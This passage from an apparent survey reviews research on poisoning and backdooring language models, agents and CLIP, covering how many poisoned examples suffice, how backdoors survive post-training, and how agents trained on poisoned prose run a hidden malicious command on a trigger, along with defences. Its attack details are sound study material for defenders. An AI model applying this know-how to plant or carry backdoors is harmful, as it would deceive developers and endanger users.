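Each of those batches held 1,024 examples, so this took over 4,000 poisoned examples. Poison is less efficient when densely packed. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and it makes only one update per batch. If a backdoor needs ten updates, it takes about 1,000 poisoned examples when poison fills a tenth of each batch and about 5,000 when it fills half. An outsider's documents would usually be spread so thinly that almost every one would land in a different batch, which is the most efficient arrangement.

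### A hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, which let the researchers vary the amount of clean data far more. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

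where n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. To keep the success rate the same when the dataset grows from n₁ to n₂, the attacker needs this many more poisoned examples:

ln( ln n₂ / ln n₁ ) / ln(1 / 0.86).

When the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the formula gives an increase of 0.51 / 0.15, or between three and four poisoned examples. If the attacker instead needed to poison a fixed share of the dataset, the number would rise a hundredfold. The formula only summarizes these experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

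They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

### The number depends on the attack

Even if one attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, other attacks may need a different number. In the GPT-3.5 tests, the number depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, but at the lowest the attacker needed 90 examples.

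In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. When a trigger was present, the agent was meant to do the requested work and also take a harmful action without mentioning it. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

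Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 would have made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. These results support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also show that a few hundred poisoned examples are not always enough, even when they make up a large part of the dataset.

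Success depended heavily on chance near the threshold. In one setting, four runs differed only in their random starting conditions, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost the same, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

The share of poison did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the harmful action on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Clean examples seem to teach the model when not to act, so an attacker who poisons most of a small dataset is more likely to be caught.

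At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that, with LoRA fine-tuning, about 23 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer did so in a 7-billion-parameter one. These experiments differ in too many ways for us to explain the whole range from 15 to 1,000. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) avoids assuming that a success rate from one experiment applies to another, and the same caution is sensible for poison counts.

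All these counts are for poison already in the training data. They don't measure how many pages an attacker must publish to get 250 of them included. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies that question by estimating how much content posted in public discussions survives web crawling and filtering.

### Backdoors after clean training

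Post-training follows pretraining and turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. They may then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. If this training is clean, it could remove a backdoor the model learned earlier.

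The first results were mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved like unpoisoned ones. But Souly and colleagues report that most of the backdoors meant to make these models comply with harmful requests did not survive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also used a lenient definition of persistence, which included any attack that still had a measurable effect after post-training, even if that effect was much weaker than before.

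In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that made it insert vulnerabilities into code. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models. Because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained in the backdoors after pretraining, their experiment shows how durable a well-learned backdoor can be, but not whether an outsider could create one with a few documents.

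Souly and colleagues didn't put their 72 pretrained models through post-training. In their other tests, clean training weakened the backdoors and often removed them:

- When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version had started with a success rate close to 100%.
- When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.
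- When they trained the backdoored GPT-3.5 on 100 German questions with English answers, the success rate fell below 30%. Similar training on up to 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

The last test favoured the defender because the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. They could therefore train directly against it, although their examples did not include the trigger. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have no reason to choose those examples.

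Training on ordinary tasks can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer builds a software-engineering agent from a model that someone else has backdoored. Before the developer's training, the trigger worked in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates, it worked in 8 cases for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on more tasks then changed each count by at most one, leaving them at 7, 20 and 8.

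Reinforcement learning may do so little to remove the poison's effect because it adjusts behaviour that the model shows during that training. If the trigger never appears then, the harmful action doesn't either, so the training can't discourage it.

### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that issue computer commands, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The attacker wanted the finished agent to run a chosen malicious command whenever it encountered a trigger.

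The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on one company's computers, so the company's own staff could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request.

They tested each agent 32 times on about 1,000 requests and counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 attempts produced the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, after all the clean training:

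| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least 1 of 32 (%) | Natural trigger, single attempt (%) | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 (%) | Rare trigger, single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The 32-attempt figure is relevant to an attacker who can wait, since many users may encounter the trigger many times. But it overstates the backdoor's reliability, since a single attempt with the natural trigger worked about half the time in the 4-billion-parameter model.

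The two figures for the rare trigger also show that its successes were concentrated. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a small set of requests and almost never on the rest.

The poison was hard to notice in tests without a trigger. The finished agents never produced the command on one set of clean requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on another. They also performed about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

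Post-training made this backdoor succeed more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the natural trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of requests after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the fact that the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests. Once supervised fine-tuning had trained it on that format, the model could act on the association it had learned in pretraining. DPO and reinforcement learning then left the success rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and 92.7%.

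Success also rose with model size but varied widely between runs. For the natural trigger, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 87.9% to 96.7% in the 4-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues expect still larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. Zhan and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since their 30-billion-parameter model retained less of its backdoor than their 7-billion-parameter one, although those backdoors came from fine-tuning.

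### Stating a rule or acting it out

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The second stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command.

Imitated conversations did much worse than prose, even though they resemble what the agent will later see. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they succeeded on 3.2% of requests with the natural trigger, compared with 92.7% for prose. With the rare trigger, they succeeded on 0.0%, compared with 10.5% for prose.

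The researchers' explanation is that the model learns different things from the two kinds of document. From an imitated conversation, it learns a pattern of response. Post-training can overwrite that pattern because post-training consists largely of clean conversations. The attacker also doesn't know which conversation format the developer will use, and the experiment deliberately left the real one out of the poison. From prose, the model learns what appears to be a fact about the world, which it can use in any format. Training on computer use doesn't normally contradict that apparent fact, so the model keeps the false rule and gains the ability to act on it.

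Hu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately. The prose documents also varied more in style, which might account for part of their advantage.

This may also help explain why post-training removed some backdoors and not others. Souly and colleagues trained their models to answer in English, which directly opposed the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the clean data contradicted the false rule. Hu and colleagues also used only 200 tasks for clean reinforcement learning, and a large developer's post-training might remove more.

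### Fewer documents

The main runs by Hu and colleagues don't test count against share, because models of every size saw the same number of tokens and the same amount of poison. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and varied the number of poisoned documents. All of the runs in this table used prose and the rare trigger:

| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate (%) | Success in at least 1 of 32 attempts, after all training (%) |
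|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 | 2,500 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 4 billion | 100 | 2,500 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 billion | 15 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 | 50,000 | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Neither hypothesis fits the last three rows. If the outcome depended on the count, the success rates should be similar, and if it depended on the share, the smallest model should be the most vulnerable. But each row comes from a single training run. At the full 0.1% rate, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

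Hu and colleagues' backdoor failed completely with 250 documents in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers. Those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens in total. The result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were about eight times as long.

The closest comparison by token count is the 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The agent produced the malicious command in only 0.07% of individual attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests. Running a particular command is more specific than writing gibberish, and this backdoor also had to survive three stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues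 measured theirs right after pretraining. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

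## What is different about poisoning a model used zero-shot?

Researchers can isolate the effect of zero-shot use with CLIP by testing the same poisoned network both zero-shot and with a linear probe trained on it. If an attack works equally well in both cases, zero-shot use isn't what makes the model vulnerable. Zero-shot use might change the risk for six plausible reasons, but most published comparisons also change the attack, the data or the model, so they don't isolate its effect.

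### An embedding instead of a label

An attacker who mislabels an image in an ordinary classifier's training set pushes the model towards the answer they want. Carlini and Terzis argue that CLIP is harder to poison because the attacker can only influence an image's embedding, and must then hope that whoever later uses the model will misclassify that embedding.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, show how an attacker can control the embedding and still fail. Their attacker edits a clean image network f directly to produce a backdoored version f′, so this is not data poisoning. The attacker takes one reference picture r of the target class, such as a truck, and a set of ordinary images x. Let s be the similarity of two embeddings and x ⊕ e an image with the trigger e. The attacker adjusts f′ to make three similarities as high as possible:

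- s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)), so that any image with the trigger resembles the truck;
- s(f′(r), f(r)), so that the truck's own embedding stays where it was;
- s(f′(x), f(x)), so that images without the trigger also stay where they were.

In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on the backdoored network with clean labelled images. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with one truck picture as the reference, 11.6% with a second and 0.2% with a third. The classifier did not recognise the second and third trucks as trucks, so it also did not label images that resembled them as trucks, as the attacker intended. Using all three pictures together raised the success rate to 99.2%.

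Because this happened with a trained classifier, the problem isn't limited to zero-shot use. Anyone who attacks a pretrained image network has to influence a decision that someone else makes later. None of these papers poisons both CLIP and an ordinary classifier with the same images, number of poisoned examples and goal, so it's unclear how much harder this makes the attack. Attackers of language models don't face the obstacle in this form, because they can write the unwanted answer into the training example.

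### The amount of poison

Carlini and Terzis compare their poison rates with those of earlier clean-label attacks, which needed about 1% of the training data on average. Their backdoor needed 100 times less (0.01%), and their attack on a single image needed 10,000 times less (0.0001%). But the earlier attacks had to use correctly labelled images because they targeted datasets that people review. Carlini and Terzis paired images with the wrong captions in datasets that nobody reviews, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the attack type.

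Dirty-label attacks on ordinary classifiers are a better comparison for the attacks on CLIP. At a poison rate of about 0.01%, Chen and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time, and Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in CLIP succeeded about 50% of the time. The sunglasses were much larger than the patch Carlini and Terzis used, and the two models did different jobs, so this doesn't prove that CLIP is harder to poison, but it removes most of the reason to think CLIP is a hundred times easier to poison.

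The poisoning rate for single images is so low partly because the dataset is so large. Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used one poisoned image and Carlini and Terzis's attack used three, but Shafahi's dataset was so much smaller that its poisoning rate was about 500 times higher.

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) compared backdoor attacks on the same type of model. They trained CLIP from scratch on the 3 million pairs of CC-3M, with 1,500 poisoned images each time. When they put a patch on random images and replaced the captions with ones about bananas, the backdoor succeeded 99.94% of the time. In a clean-label version, they put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the backdoor succeeded 83.58% of the time. Correct captions therefore weakened the attack, but because the first attack was already close to 100%, we can't tell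 from these figures how many more clean-label images an attacker would need to match it.

That 83.58% is far higher than the success rate in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where clean-label backdoors worked about 1% of the time against classifiers trained from scratch, even with 1% of the data poisoned. But the benchmark allowed only faint changes to the training images, while Bansal and colleagues used a visible patch.

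Training details alone can make a large difference. The success rate of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor stayed below 80% with the same number of poisoned images, dataset and type of image network as Bansal and colleagues' backdoor. Bansal and colleagues used captions that resembled the test prompts, smaller batches and about twice as many passes through the data. If such choices can change the success rate by 20 points, we can learn little about the effect of the model alone by comparing results across different models, datasets and attacks.

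Even if a fair test found CLIP easier to poison, that would be evidence about contrastive pretraining on web data rather than zero-shot use, because a linear probe trained on CLIP relies on the same poisoned network.

### No classifier trained on clean data

Carlini and Terzis tested whether a linear probe would protect its user, since it learns the classes from clean labelled images and might be unaffected by the poison's changes to the embeddings. They trained probes on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. In their targeted attacks, the probe misclassified the chosen image if and only if the zero-shot classifier did, so the clean labels gave no protection. Some of their backdoors worked against the zero-shot classifier but not against the probe, and they had no explanation for the difference.

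*BadCLIP++* reports a much larger gap. Its authors attacked OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, normally by fine-tuning it on 500,000 image-text pairs with 1,500 poisoned ones among them. The aim was to make CLIP see bananas wherever the trigger appeared. They then tested each poisoned model both ways on ImageNet:

| Attack | Success with zero-shot classification (%) | Success with a linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
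| Visible patch, as in *BadNets* | 97.00 | 0.19 |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 99.62 | 0.01 |
| *BadEncoder* | 88.97 | 1.38 |
| *BadCLIP* (Liang and colleagues) | 98.81 | 76.00 |
| *BadCLIP++* | 99.99 | 87.43 |

The likely explanation is that a zero-shot classifier compares an image with text, while a probe relies on what it has learned from real banana photographs. A simple trigger can move an image close to captions about bananas without making it resemble those photographs, so the probe doesn't classify it as a banana. Liang and colleagues designed their trigger to resemble both the captions and the photographs, and *BadCLIP++* follows the same principle, which would explain why these two attacks also work against probes. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks affected both classifiers alike. The figures also come from a paper that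 proposes one of the attacks in the comparison.

An attacker who can edit the network directly may not face this gap. Jia and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's CLIP so that it would classify any image with the trigger as a truck. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time with zero-shot classification and 99.81% with a classifier trained on labelled images. It also succeeded more than 99% of the time on traffic signs and house numbers, although the target class differed between the two uses there. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which also edits the image network, reports 100% success for both uses on Caltech 101, a set of everyday objects.

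These results are hard to reconcile with the 1.38% that *BadCLIP++* reports for the same attack. One reason may be that Jia and colleagues' attacker picks a reference picture to suit a particular dataset and class, and the attack fails when that picture doesn't fit. Their trained classifier was also a small neural network rather than a linear classifier.

Fine-tuning the image network on labelled data changes its embeddings, whereas training a probe leaves them as they are. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, the embeddings of an image with and without the trigger had an average cosine similarity of only 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning on clean images raised the poisoned model's figure to about 0.65, and the backdoor no longer worked. Zero-shot users don't do this fine-tuning either.

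But training a classifier also gives an attacker another dataset to poison. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* assumes that the pretrained network is clean and poisons only the labelled images used to train the linear layer. The attacker uses Gradient Canceling to calculate which embeddings would make training produce bad weights, then alters real images, keeping their labels correct, until they have roughly those embeddings.

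A zero-shot user has no labelled training set, so they avoid attacks that poison one, including feature collisions like those of Shafahi and colleagues. Another such attack targeted a linear layer that was trained on CIFAR-10 and used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Poison equal to 3% of the labelled data lowered accuracy from 93.03% to 71.50%. The loss was much smaller, from 89.71% to 83.41%, when the network had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 as well. The attacker knew the network, the training data and the training method. About a tenth of the poisoned images in the ImageNet experiment had unusually extreme pixel values.

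For language models, correct worked examples in the prompt may offer similar protection, as they did against Xu and colleagues' poisoned instructions.

### Classes chosen after the attack

An attacker who poisons an ordinary classifier knows that the target class will be one of its possible outputs. With CLIP, the user writes the list of classes later, perhaps years after the poison entered the training data, so the attacker cannot be sure that the list will include the target class.

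Suppose an attacker has pushed one photograph of a dog towards "basketball". The similarity scores below are invented:

| Prompt | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a basketball | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| a photo of a volleyball | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| a photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| a photo of a cat | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| a photo of a car | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The poisoned model always picks the highest score on the user's list:

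- If the list is dog, cat and basketball, the answer is "basketball" and the attack succeeds.
- If it is dog, cat and volleyball, the answer is "volleyball". This is wrong, but it isn't what the attacker wanted.
- If it is dog, cat and car, the answer is "dog", and the user has no sign that anything is wrong.

In the last case the model is still poisoned. If the user adds "basketball" to the list a year later, the attack starts to work without further training. Published success rates don't measure this because they normally count how often the model gives the target class, which requires that class to be on the list.

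*BadCLIP++* comes closest to testing a missing class, although it uses linear probes. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has no banana class, so the researchers counted answers from a related group of classes. Their attack produced such an answer for 86.6% of images with the trigger, compared with 47.7% for Liang and colleagues' attack and 0.7% for the simple patch. On images of house numbers, where nothing resembles a banana, 76.9% of triggered images got the same digit. These results fit the invented example, in which the model assigns the image to the nearest available class.

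A similar measure on pet breeds is less convincing, because one attack scored 68% on it but succeeded only 2.9% of the time with zero-shot classification on ImageNet. The measure may mostly reflect how common the related breeds are.

All these results come from probes, so the problem of the missing class extends beyond zero-shot use. Whoever trains a probe also chooses the classes after the attack. A zero-shot user can change the classes more easily, by editing a line of text, and can also change their wording. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) found that a backdoor's success rate depends on the prompts. The usual template gave both the highest success rate and the best accuracy on clean images. Other prompts made the model less accurate and generally lowered the backdoor's success rate.

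Switching to a new set of classes doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor if the set still includes its target. In *CLIP-Inspector*'s run of the prompt-learning attack by Bai and colleagues, average accuracy was 12.9 points lower on unseen classes than on seen ones, but the attack success rate was only 2.3 points lower. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 47.9%, while the trigger still worked 96.7% of the time. The backdoor therefore transferred to new classes better than accuracy did, though some of the unseen classes may have been harder to recognise.

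### No labelled images to test on

Anyone who trains a probe has labelled images and can set some aside to test it, but a zero-shot user may have none. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) assumes that defenders have neither clean validation data nor access to the model's weights. This assumption doesn't show how many users are in that position.

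Even a labeled test set would not reveal most of the attacks on CLIP, because they barely affect accuracy on clean images. Most of those in *BadCLIP++*, for example, lower ImageNet accuracy by only about one percentage point. The lack of labels matters more for indiscriminate attacks, which ordinary testing usually reveals. None of the experiments described here measured an indiscriminate attack on a zero-shot classifier, so they provide no direct evidence of how much damage could go unnoticed.

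A user without labelled data could miss poisoning, since they could easily miss even an ordinary failure. In Jia and colleagues' tests, CLIP without a backdoor classified only 11.7% of house-number digits correctly when used zero-shot, barely better than guessing among ten digits. A classifier trained on the same network's embeddings reached 70.6%.

Public benchmarks provide some protection, because other people test a popular model and would notice if its accuracy fell everywhere. They might not notice damage to the few classes that one user cares about. Attribute-based classifiers have the same weakness, as the zebra example showed.

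The user can often fix this cheaply. If they expect 90% accuracy and label 100 test images, chance alone typically moves the result by about

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three points.

They would easily notice a loss of 20 points, but could not distinguish a loss of three from bad luck.

### One model, many users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* that pretraining a large model usually takes weeks or months, so developers tend to start from a model that someone else has trained. One successful attack on that model can then reach everyone who builds on it.

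Jia and colleagues showed that a single backdoored network can carry several attacks. They planted three triggers in one image network, each aimed at a different dataset, then trained a classifier for each dataset on clean images. The attacks succeeded 93.4% of the time on traffic signs and 100% of the time on house numbers and everyday objects. This risk doesn't depend on zero-shot use, since each attack worked through a trained classifier.

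Poisoning may still affect people who use a model zero-shot more evenly than people who fine-tune it. Everyone who uses CLIP zero-shot has the same weights, while fine-tuning the whole network may weaken or remove a backdoor. But not every attack affects every zero-shot user. A backdoor that makes the model label images as bananas is of little use against someone who sorts X-rays, and an attack on one photograph matters only to people who give the model that photograph.

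| Possible difference | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls an embedding, not a label | Shared with other pretrained image models | *BadEncoder* faced the same problem with trained classifiers; how much harder it makes an attack is unproven |
| Far less poison is enough | Unproven | The usual comparison sets wrong captions against correct labels |
| The user trains no classifier on clean data | Specific to zero-shot use | Many backdoors failed against linear probes, but targeted attacks did not, and a probe's own training data can be poisoned |
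| The user picks the classes after the attack | Mostly shared with other pretrained models | Probe users also choose their classes later; only the ability to change them by editing text is specific to zero-shot use |
| The user has no labelled test set | Specific to zero-shot use, but its effect is unproven | Probe users always have labels; no experiment here measured a general loss that went unnoticed |
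| One poisoned model serves many users | Shared with all pretrained models | One backdoored network affected three separately trained classifiers |

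## Which defences work, and which carry over to zero-shot use?

Researchers designed most of the older defences for datasets in which every example has one label from a fixed list. Web captions and a language model's answers don't come from a fixed list, so a defence that goes through the data class by class may not work on them. However, some defences use the labels in only one step, and researchers have found ways to replace it.

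### Searching each class for a second group

A backdoored classifier labels both ordinary speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It recognises the former by their content and the latter by the sticker, and its last hidden layer usually represents the two differently.

Researchers at IBM proposed activation clustering in 2018 to find this difference. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's outputs for every example labelled "speed limit". The defender then compresses these outputs to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. In a clean class, the split is fairly arbitrary and the clusters are similar in size. In a poisoned class, the larger cluster tends to contain the real speed-limit signs and the smaller one the stop signs with stickers. The defender removes the smaller cluster and retrains the model.

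Tran, Li and Madry published a related method, spectral signatures, in the same year. For each class, the defender computes the average feature vector μ and the direction v in which the features vary most. Each example x then gets the score

s(x) = ( (f(x) − μ) · v )².

If the poisoned examples form a separate group, much of the variation comes from the gap between them and the clean examples, so v points roughly from one group to the other. Suppose 900 clean examples lie near 0 along v and 100 poisoned ones lie near 10. The average is 1, so the clean examples score about 1 and the poisoned ones about 81. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains.

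Both methods fail if the poison doesn't form a distinct cluster. Shafahi and colleagues needed only a single image, which can't form one. A contractor who controls the training can also add a loss term that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of clean ones.

Both methods also need class labels, because they compare each example with others of the same class. Captions are nearly all different, and a defender who grouped them by keyword would have to guess the attacker's word. Huang and colleagues instead look at each pair's nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. Poisoned pairs have unusually sparse neighbourhoods, so standard outlier detection can find them without labels.

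### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the finished model F and some clean images. For each class c, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets the pixels that the pattern covers, to minimise

loss( F((1 − m)x + mΔ), c ) + λ‖m‖

over many images x. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model predict c, and the second when the pattern covers little of the image. In a clean model, it takes a large pattern to turn arbitrary pictures into a given class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so a small pattern is enough. If nine classes need about 100 pixels each and the tenth needs only 14, the tenth is probably the attacker's target, and the 14-pixel pattern is probably close to the trigger. The defender can then retrain the model on images that have this pattern and the correct labels.

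The search works poorly if the trigger is large or differs from image to image. It also can't find a trigger like a striped wall, because no small fixed pattern reproduces it. It can't detect targeted attacks, because they have no trigger.

This defence runs once per class, so it needs a fixed list of classes. CLIP users can put any phrase on the list, and the defender would have to guess which one the attacker targeted. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues removed the need for a target class. They search for a small patch that makes the embeddings of unrelated pictures similar, which is the effect Carlini and Terzis measured in their poisoned models.

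### Outvoting the poison

None of these methods guarantees anything about an attack the defender hasn't anticipated. A distance filter, like the one in the class-mean example, limits the harm each poisoned point can do, but only for a very simple model. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives a guarantee for any kind of model.

The defender divides the training set into separate parts, using a rule that depends only on the content of each example, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on the class of each image. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

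Suppose 51 models vote on a picture of a stop sign. In the worst case, every poisoned example lands in a different part and turns a correct vote into a vote for the runner-up:

| Poisoned examples | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 15 | Stop |
| 5 | 31 | 20 | Stop |
| 10 | 26 | 25 | Stop |
| 11 | 25 | 26 | Speed limit |

The prediction is therefore safe against any ten poisoned examples, whatever they look like. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the safe number is

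(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

Each model sees so little data that the guarantee is weaker when the task is harder to learn. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could protect at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, they could protect half of the test images against only nine added images.

Voting doesn't need labelled training data or a list of classes in advance. Several CLIP models, each trained on its own share of the image-caption pairs, could vote on whatever classes the user supplies. Carlini and Terzis's attack with three poisoned pairs worked 40% of the time. To withstand three, the winning class would need a lead of seven votes, so seven models might be enough. Their backdoor experiment used 300 poisoned pairs, which would require a lead of 601 votes and therefore at least 601 models. Each model would train on at most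 5,000 of CC-3M's 3 million pairs, far too few for useful zero-shot accuracy.

Two good open-ended answers to the same question rarely use the same words, so the defender can't count votes unless the answer comes from a short list.

### Swapping captions during pretraining

A defence for CLIP can instead use the captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) presents RoCLIP, which every few epochs pairs each image with the caption most similar to it in a large random pool, rather than with its own caption. If a photo of a dog has a caption about basketball, the closest caption in the pool is probably about a dog, so training moves the photo's embedding back towards those of captions about dogs.

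RoCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 12.5% and of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%. Both targeted-attack figures are multiples of 1/16, so they may come from as few as 16 attempts. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of nearly a third of the correct answers, although the paper describes the model's zero-shot performance as on par with ordinary CLIP.

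RoCLIP should also do little against clean-label poison. If an attacker puts a patch on real pictures of bananas, the closest captions in the pool are still about bananas, so the model can still learn to connect the patch with bananas.

SafeCLIP, another defence for pretraining, first trains CLIP's image network on images alone and its text network on text alone. It then filters out suspicious image-text pairs. Yao and colleagues report that their attacks, which use improved captions or triggers in the text, get past both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

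### Repairing a poisoned CLIP

Most users get CLIP already trained, so they can't change its pretraining. Bansal and colleagues developed CleanCLIP to repair a trained model by fine-tuning it on clean captioned images.

Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss barely weakened the backdoor. After the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs without the trigger, the patch still worked on 99.8% of images.

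CleanCLIP therefore adds a second loss that never compares images with text. For each image x_j, the defender makes an altered copy x̃_j, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. The loss is

−log [ exp(cos(f(x_j), f(x̃_j)) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x_j), f(x̃_k)) / τ) ],

which is low when an image's embedding is close to that of its own copy and far from those of other images' copies. A matching loss does the same for captions. Because the backdoor is a link between a visual pattern and a text, Bansal and colleagues reason that training each network separately should weaken the link. The usual CLIP loss remains in the mix to keep pictures and words aligned. When they used only the new loss, the patch's success rate fell to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.1% to 13.1%.

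The table shows the results with both losses. The first four models trained from scratch on CC-3M with 1,500 poisoned images, and the last is OpenAI's CLIP after fine-tuning on poisoned data:

| Backdoor | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Zero-shot accuracy before (%) | Zero-shot accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.94 | 10.46 | 19.06 | 18.10 |
| Pattern blended into the image | 99.45 | 9.80 | 18.33 | 18.14 |
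| Slight warping of the image | 99.17 | 0.10 | 18.83 | 18.69 |
| Patch with correct captions | 83.58 | 11.08 | 19.33 | 18.99 |
| Patch in OpenAI's CLIP | 94.6 | 17 | 58.4 | 57 |

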